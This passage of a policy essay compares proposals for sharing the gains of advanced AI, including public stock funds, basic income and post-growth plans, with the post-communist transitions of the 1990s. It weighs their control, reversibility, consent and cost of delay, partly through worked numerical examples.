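| Post-growth economy | The economy's purpose, limits on resources and incomes, an end to profit as the aim of AI companies | How much is "enough", the full economics of AGI |
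| Sanders's bill | Public ownership of half of AI companies' stock, who votes the shares, the yearly payout | How Congress spends the money, most of the wider economy |
| AI Frontiers roadmap | The order of the phases, the expectation that the economic system will change completely | Each country's choice of policies |
| OpenAI's 20 ideas | A market economy that shares its gains widely | Which ideas to adopt, how large they should be, who pays |
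| Viatopia | Conditions for choosing a future well | The final society, how to weigh the conditions |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Human control, safeguards before each step | Nearly everything about the economy |

The order of the first two is debatable, because Sanders's bill is much more exact and companies would have to comply within months if Congress passed it. O'Neill and colleagues come first because their plan would change the purpose of the whole economy, while his bill would change who owns one industry.

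## How the plans fare against the record

Few writers have compared society after AI with the post-communist transitions, and none seems to have published a full comparison. Ivan Krastev, the Bulgarian political scientist who traced eastern Europe's resentment to copying the West, comes closest. In the interview *Ivan Krastev im Ö1-Studio* (Wolf 2026), he says that people in a transition can describe the next stage, whether or not they like it. Today, he says, they can see that something is ending but not what is beginning, partly because of AI. He recalls that eastern Europeans named open borders as both the best thing about the period after 1989 and the thing that scared them most. He thinks people now hope for and fear AI in the same way.

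In *Shock therapy comes home to roost*, Gilman compares the reforms of the 1990s with DOGE, the Trump administration's campaign to cut the US federal government. Gilman argues that the people in charge of both thought gradual change would give institutions time to resist. But eastern Europe's economies had stagnated for decades, while the American economy was the strongest in the world.

Neither of them tests particular plans for AI against what happened after 1989. The five tests below are therefore inferences from the transition record, and nobody can yet check them against an economy transformed by AI. They cover what control citizens gain from holding shares, what happens if old arrangements fail before new ones work, which institutions a plan needs in place first, whether people can undo a step, and who consents and who gets help.

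### What a citizen's share controls

A Russian voucher bought about 0.004 percent of an average firm, and managers ended up in control. A citizen's stake in an American AI company would be far smaller. If the government divided half of such a company equally among 340 million people, each would own about 0.00000015 percent. Nobody could influence the company with a stake that small, so any control would have to come from pooling votes.

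Trammell and Ho point out that shares can come with or without votes, and that new kinds of ownership could let small shareholders veto certain changes. They also think a state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than owning shares themselves. Sanders's bill proposes such a fund, with seven commissioners voting half of the stock. That would avoid Russia's problem of scattered owners, but the Czech investment funds also held large blocks of shares, and many of them answered to banks partly owned by the state. Citizens could influence the commissioners only through the president and Congress.

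Many people may not need control of companies to share in their profits. Millions of Americans own index funds, never vote their shares and still receive dividends, because American courts protect small shareholders far better than Russian courts did in 1993. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, though they have no say in the companies it owns.

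This is a good objection, but Alaska also shows the objection's limits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but leaves the dividend to ordinary politics. A government would find it harder to take back shares that citizens held in their own names, as long as the courts stayed independent.

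A fund can also own the wrong assets. *Russia and the Post-Soviet Rent Opportunity*, from an advocacy site, reports that Russia's vouchers spread ownership of about 15,000 firms but left out the largest oil, mining and metals companies.

If Manidis and Roberts (2026) are right, a fund full of shares in AI developers could lose much of its value while the economy boomed, without anyone intending it. In *The Commanding Heights*, they argue that the people who start a technological revolution rarely keep the wealth it creates. Gutenberg went insolvent, and the great railroad fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive. Manidis and Roberts think new AI models become commodities within months, so lasting gains will go to whoever controls the scarce things AI needs to be useful. Their paper is an essay that relies on well-chosen examples rather than a study.

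Sanders's bill reduces this risk by covering data centres, computing equipment and robotics too. It would still not cover a bank or drug company that made its fortune by using AI. A fund that owned a share of the whole stock market would not depend on predicting the winners, though it would have less say over AI developers.

### When the old system stops first

Soviet planners lost their power over deliveries before firms had other suppliers or courts that could enforce contracts, and production collapsed. The corresponding arrangements today are wages, the taxes on them and the insurance that comes with a job, all of which depend on human labour being scarce. Weston, in *The Next Great Transformation Needs a Great Transition*, adds education, bargaining power and social status to that list.

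The US government collects about $1.7 trillion a year in payroll taxes, roughly a third of its revenue, and about half of Americans have health insurance through an employer. If total pay fell by a fifth, payroll tax revenue would fall by about a fifth too, just when more people needed help. Sanders's fund could not fill a large gap, because the yearly payout his office expects would equal only about a fifth of payroll taxes.

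The losses might also come suddenly. AI Frontiers cites research finding that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Lower tax revenue and weaker consumer spending would then make the recession worse. A government could therefore learn little from slow AI adoption in good years about how many jobs a recession would eliminate. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, sees no apparent effect on the job market so far. But she also cites research from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which she heads, finding that demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 10 percent in the Asia-Pacific region.

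On the other hand, nobody proposes to abolish wages by decree, the way Russia freed most of its prices. Firms will adopt AI over time, and parliaments can adjust taxes and benefits every year. Rich countries also have payment systems that they can expand in an emergency. In the financial crisis of 2008, Germany used *Kurzarbeit*, which replaces part of the pay that workers lose when their hours are cut, and avoided a rise in unemployment. Poland supported many of its laid-off workers through its existing pension system.

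That answer is convincing if the change takes ten or twenty years, but weaker if it takes three, because new systems work badly at first. In its first quarter, Russia's value added tax brought in only half of what firms owed.

China ran a new system beside the old one, while Russia replaced the old system first and tried to repair the new one later. A country could follow China's approach with taxes. It could introduce a low tax on capital or AI profits while wages still provided most of its revenue, learn how companies avoid the tax, and cut payroll taxes only once the new revenue arrived. OpenAI's idea of support that expands automatically with disruption also leaves existing benefits in place.

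### What a state needs beforehand

In the 1990s, governments could free prices and small businesses if they could collect taxes and control money creation. Large firms with many scattered owners also needed courts, auditors and regulators.

By the same reasoning, a basic income needs little beyond a working tax office and a reliable list of residents. Universal basic capital needs a share registry and protection against fraud. It also needs rules on selling the shares, because many people with little money will sell early and cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers. A public fund that votes half of an industry's stock needs managers who can resist both the companies and the government of the day. Sanders's bill gives large companies only 90 days to split off their AI businesses, so the companies, the tax authorities and the new commission would have to learn their roles at the same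 time.

The post-growth plan would require the most from the state, which would have to cap incomes and wealth, guarantee jobs and put AI companies under collective ownership, while people and capital could move abroad. Altman and Brockman's limits would leave the economy alone but would need inspectors with access to competing companies' unreleased models, ideally in both the United States and China.

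China's experience is the best reason not to insist on good institutions first. The Carnegie Endowment recounts Yingyi Qian's idea of "transitional institutions", which China's reformers used instead of trying to build the best institutions immediately. It also describes two situations in which a country can get stuck. In one, nobody trusts business owners, so they gain nothing by earning a good reputation. In the other, owners behave well and the public wants officials to protect their property. The Russian economist Alexander Auzan suggested moving from the first to the second in two steps, with a temporary arrangement in between.

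A government could therefore start with something imperfect, such as putting a small stake in AI companies into an existing public pension fund. Like China's village enterprises, a temporary arrangement for AI would need a way to end it and managers with a reason to run it well. Half of the industry's stock is too much to take at the start of such an arrangement.

### What people can undo

In Dewatripont and Roland's model, the cost of undoing a reform is one of the main reasons to go in steps. The plans differ greatly in how much they would cost to undo.

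| Measure | What undoing it would involve |
|---|---|
| Extra support above a set threshold | Nothing, since support shrinks when the disruption does |
| Basic income | A vote to stop the payments, which hurts people who have come to depend on them |
| Limits on AI capability | A decision to lift them, though nobody could easily recall an AI system released too early |
| Public fund with half of AI stock | Selling or cancelling the shares, after many of the original investors have sold theirs at a loss |
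| Universal basic capital | Taking property from citizens, some of whom have already sold it |
| Post-growth economy | Finding new owners for the AI companies and winning back investors who left |

Doing nothing also becomes harder to reverse, so a government that waits to keep its options open may end up with fewer of them. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, passes on a colleague's point that the American government could have wound down the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash, whereas stopping the AI boom now would be very costly for the American economy. Georgieva reports that the largest cloud companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance rose from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. The more people's savings depend on AI companies succeeding in their present form, the more it will cost to change that form.

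Some people would object to making a plan easy to undo, because citizens who can no longer strike could not defend a payment that a parliament can easily stop. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome, in which the rich turn against public education and refuse to support a basic income.

The reformers of the 1990s also wanted to bind their successors, with mixed results. Poland's free prices lasted, but its independent courts came under attack 25 years later. In Hungary, Orbán's party had enough seats to write a new constitution by itself, so a constitutional guarantee depends on the opposition being able to win a third of the seats.

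A plan could make a right hard to remove while keeping the details easy to change. For example, a constitution could guarantee every citizen an equal share of publicly owned capital, while ordinary law settled how much capital that should be, which assets to buy and who should manage them. If those arrangements worked badly, people could fix them without reopening the question of whether everyone deserves a share. Alaska protected the capital in its Permanent Fund but not the payment to residents, and politicians cut the payment.

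### Who agrees and who gets help

Most Americans support a fund like the one Sanders proposes. In 1991, most Hungarians approved of the change to a market economy, but by 2009 fewer than half did. Early support for a goal is weak evidence of how people will feel about the results.

Good results may not be enough to keep a plan in place. IZA World of Labor's *Is the post-communist transition over?* concludes that successful reforms do not automatically create support for further ones. Societies strongly supported reform only after they had seen that reversing it brought corruption and unequal opportunities. If the same holds for AI, voters could reject even a dividend that works well in favor of a party promising something else.

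In Complexity Science Hub's *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, the economist says that society should fully compensate people who lose from AI. The plans for sharing out capital fall far short of this at first. For someone who loses a job paying $60,000, a $1,000 dividend replaces a sixtieth of the salary, and a shareholder whose wealth has just doubled would get the same $1,000. Wage insurance and early pensions more directly reach the people who lose.

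A national plan also leaves out foreigners. Georgieva estimates that about 40 percent of the world's jobs are exposed to AI. If American companies replace a call-centre worker in Manila, an American fund would share the gains with people in Ohio, and none of the wealth funds described here would pay the worker anything.

Demanding consent for these plans raises a problem, because nobody has voted for the spread of AI either. If a plan needs broad agreement and AI companies' decisions do not, the companies decide by default. It is fairer to compare how much say people would have under a plan with how much they have now.

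A government could also ask for consent more than once. Poles and Hungarians voted on joining the EU in 2003, after living with markets and elections for more than a decade, so they knew much better than in 1989 what they were choosing. A law creating a wealth fund or a basic income could require a vote after ten years on whether to keep, change or end it.

### No model next door

The situation after AI differs from 1989 in four important ways, the clearest being that no existing society can serve as a model. Eurozine's *‘The future was next to you’*, another interview with Krastev, takes its title from how close the model was for eastern Europeans. East Germans were closest of all, because they joined a country that already had the laws, currency and courts other reformers were trying to build. Yet Ther (2019), in *The price of unity*, finds that rapid privatization and liberalization, together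 with the currency union of July 1990, closed many East German enterprises. A working model was therefore not enough to prevent heavy losses during the transition.

People do not even agree on what kind of society to expect after AI. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that Elon Musk predicts amazing abundance but sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots murdering everyone, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks "we're toast". Others treat the outcome as settled. Pueyo, in *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, says that the distant future, when physical resources are no longer scarce, "will be a utopia", so the problem is what to do in the interim. Many reformers in 1990 reasoned the same way, but they could point to West Germany as an existing example of the society they wanted.

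Sam Hammond, an economist at an American think tank, suggests two partial models in an interview with Forethought. He sees Estonia's digital government as a model for governing with AGI, and the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government when goods are abundant. The Emirates are a poor guide, because their wealth comes largely from oil, and foreigners do most of the work. Estonia is more interesting because it built most of its digital government after 2000, while it was still copying the West, and the Western model included nothing like it. So a country with a fixed goal can still invent things along the way if nobody forbids them.

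This difference counts strongly against fixing a detailed target. Its one advantage is that nobody will resent copying a neighbour, and no foreign officials will grade a country's progress.

Frey (2025), an economist at Oxford, gives a further reason in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. He argues that central direction works well for catching up, when the technology already exists, but badly at the frontier, where nobody knows what will work. Soviet planners could compare factories in standard industries and punish those that underperformed, but they had no such comparison for new technology. They tried to build their own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but government officials controlled its research. In California, engineers moved between start-ups that tried many ideas at once. Frey thinks France, Italy and Japan had milder versions of the same problem when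 computers arrived.

Eastern Europe after 1989 was mostly catching up, so a fixed target had a better chance there than it would in the first society to live with advanced AI.

Frey's argument also counts against O'Neill and colleagues' suggestion that AGI could make planning efficient. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that computers could replace the market, but the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. Following Hayek, Frey says that the hard part of planning was always gathering what people on the spot know, not doing the calculations.

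AI might weaken this argument in a way earlier computers did not, because an assistant that talks to millions of people every day could collect a lot of local knowledge. Frey doubts that AI can replace human experiment, but part of his evidence is that models did badly on a reasoning test, and models have improved greatly since. Some knowledge would still be missing, because people would have to try living without the need to work to find out what they want.

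Frey is equally worried about a few companies controlling AI, and notes that Nvidia made about 92 percent of the specialized processors used to train large language models. Rejecting a state blueprint therefore doesn't guarantee that many people will get to experiment.

### The cost of waiting

In 1990 Poland's government chose the date of its reforms. But competition among companies and between the United States and China drives AI progress, as The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) observes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* argues that society's technology is changing faster than its institutions. If a country reforms slowly, its economy may change before the reforms are ready.

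The earlier invented example comparing a big bang with steps can include this risk. In that example, full reform was equally likely to be worth +100 or −60, and a first step cost 10 to undo. A complete redesign of the economy would probably cost too much to undo, say 80, so the earlier case of an irreversible reform applies. The table starts from that case, with c again the cost of delay, and shows what happens if the trial is less reliable or a good outcome is less likely.

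| Assumption | All at once | Steps | Steps win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reform costs 80 to undo | 20 | 45 − c | c is below 25 |
| The first step gives the right answer three times in four | 20 | 25 − c | c is below 5 |
| The good outcome has only a one-in-three chance | −7 | 27 − c | c is below 33 |

Having no model to copy probably makes a good outcome less likely, which is a reason to proceed in steps. But a trial of basic income today takes place in an economy where most people still work and expect to go on working. Its results may not apply to an economy where they do not, and an unreliable trial justifies very little delay.

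The size of c depends on when AI transforms the economy. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it more than 50 percent likely that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel, the podcast's host, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

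Suppose that reform in steps would take ten years, from 2027 to 2036, and that each year in which AI has transformed the economy but the reform is unfinished adds a loss of 4. If the transformation comes at the start of 2029, there are eight such years, so the total loss, c, is 32, and doing everything at once is better. If it comes in 2040, the reform is already finished and c is zero.

Nobody knows which will happen, so a government has to weigh the possibilities. If the early date has a 50 percent chance, which is close to Kokotajlo's view, the expected loss from delay is 16. With Erdil's 20 percent, it is 6.4. Going in steps is better in both cases, provided the trial is reliable. If the loss from each unprepared year is 8 instead of 4, the expected losses are 32 and 12.8. Doing everything at once is then better under Kokotajlo's forecast, but going in steps is still better under Erdil's.

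In this example, the two forecasts lead to different choices only if the loss from an unprepared year is between about 6 and 16. If the loss is smaller, moving in steps is better under both forecasts, and if it is larger, the big bang is. With the less reliable trial, even a yearly loss of 4 makes the big bang better under both. A country could therefore gain more from learning how to run informative trials than from settling the argument about dates.

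The calculation probably overstates the cost of delay, because AI that outperforms every expert would not change the whole economy overnight. Georgieva says businesses, workers and consumers needed time to adapt to earlier technologies. The calculation also assumes that a country has no control over the date. Rodrik (2026) disagrees in *The Five Stages of AI Grief*. Technology companies, employers, professional groups and governments all decide how people will use AI, though its immediate benefits are so tempting that limits require commitment. If companies kept to limits like those Altman and Brockman propose, c would fall, and steps would become the better choice in more cases.

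Starting the first step in 2027 rather than 2032 would reduce the harm from delay under any forecast, and most of the measures in AI Frontiers' first phase would be useful even if AI displaced few workers.

### Growth instead of collapse

Economic activity shrank at the start of the transition in every country of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, as the economist Andrei Shleifer recalls in VoxEU's *Seven things I learned about transition from communism*. Most economists, however, expect AI to raise output. Georgieva suggests that it could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, leaving the world economy about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise be. A government with a growing economy could afford much more generous compensation than Poland could in a slump, and would have less excuse to rush a plan past voters as an emergency measure.

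Growth does not reach everyone by itself, however, as Hungarian households found after 1991.

Output could also fall. Carvalho argues that competition from AI may lead people to invest less in learning and leave them with fewer successful role models. They might then become less productive just as firms replaced them, and he thinks GDP could shrink dramatically without measures to prevent this. Few forecasts of AI's effect on growth allow for people becoming worse at their jobs, though nobody has shown that this risk is large.

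A financial crash is a more ordinary danger. Georgieva describes an industry in which the big cloud companies invest in AI developers, who then buy computing from them, and warns that a market correction could spread losses around the world. If a plan paid citizens from a fund of AI shares, and a crash in those shares caused a recession, the fund would lose value in the same year that employers made most of their automation layoffs, when people most needed the money. Plans could reduce this risk by diversifying the fund, keeping cash benefits separate from it, and basing payouts on its average value over several years.

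### States that already work

Russia's government in 1992 could not collect its taxes or control how much money the central bank created. Rich countries today can do both, and they have experienced courts, so Russia's collapse is a poor forecast for them. These strengths also give them options that Russia had lost by then, such as running new systems beside old ones for years. Both points favour making changes in steps.

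The state's advantage may not last. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could make the state despotic through surveillance, or make private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy. Carvalho adds that a few AI companies could punish a country by cutting off applications it depends on. The Soviet state also looked strong in 1980, and most of its control over the economy was gone by 1991.

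The loss of wages could also weaken states. A government that relies on workers' taxes would lose both revenue and a reason to listen to workers. If so, the best time to build new ways of raising revenue and sharing ownership is while the old ones still work.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about people becoming irrelevant to the economy, proposes preparing without a blueprint. It recommends protecting the world against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of them creates pressure to centralize power. It also recommends giving ordinary people AI of their own that extends their abilities, and making institutions depend more on human needs. These proposals set directions more than an end state, so a country could change course without abandoning them. But they are vague about who would pay, and making AI widely available may conflict with preventing its misuse.

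### How far the comparison holds

Every country in the transition kept some basic features of an economy. People did the work, owned the assets and bought the goods, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Much economic writing about AGI keeps these features and changes only the numbers. It usually assumes stable property rights, a clear line between workers and machines, and people whose wishes AI does not shape.

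If a copy of an AI can do an hour of a person's work for ten cents, employers have little reason to pay the person more than that, and nobody could live on that wage. Economists sometimes conclude that people will always find work beside better machines, because a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one to free up time for legal work. That argument still holds in theory, but a company that needs more legal work can start another copy of its AI instead of freeing up a lawyer's time.

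The transition record depends on these assumptions too, so it is a poor source of numbers for an economy after AGI. Poland's recovery, for example, is a poor guide to how fast displaced workers will find new jobs. The test of consent also becomes harder, because AI systems that know people better than their friends do could shape what those people agree to. The questions about control and reversal, meaning who can make decisions and who can change them, depend less on how the economy works. They matter more if most people lose the bargaining power that comes from their work.

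Tooze objects to historical analogies in general. He thinks people choose ones that end well, such as the defeat of fascism, the management of the nuclear arms race, or an interregnum, which suggests that a new order is coming. In his view, these analogies comfort people and hide how new their situation is.

The post-communist transitions are not on his list, but people can take similar comfort from them. Many Russian men died before the recovery, and the laid-off workers of Shenyang saw little of it, yet it is easy to see that terrible decade as necessary for a good outcome because most of central Europe is now far richer than in 1989. After AI there may be no recovery at all, because new firms may not want workers as they eventually did in the factory towns of the 1990s.

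Tooze's warning applies most to people who model their planned outcome on Poland. It applies less to someone who uses Russia's vouchers or the Czech funds to look for weaknesses in a proposal, because a fund whose managers answer to the wrong people has the same fault in any economy.
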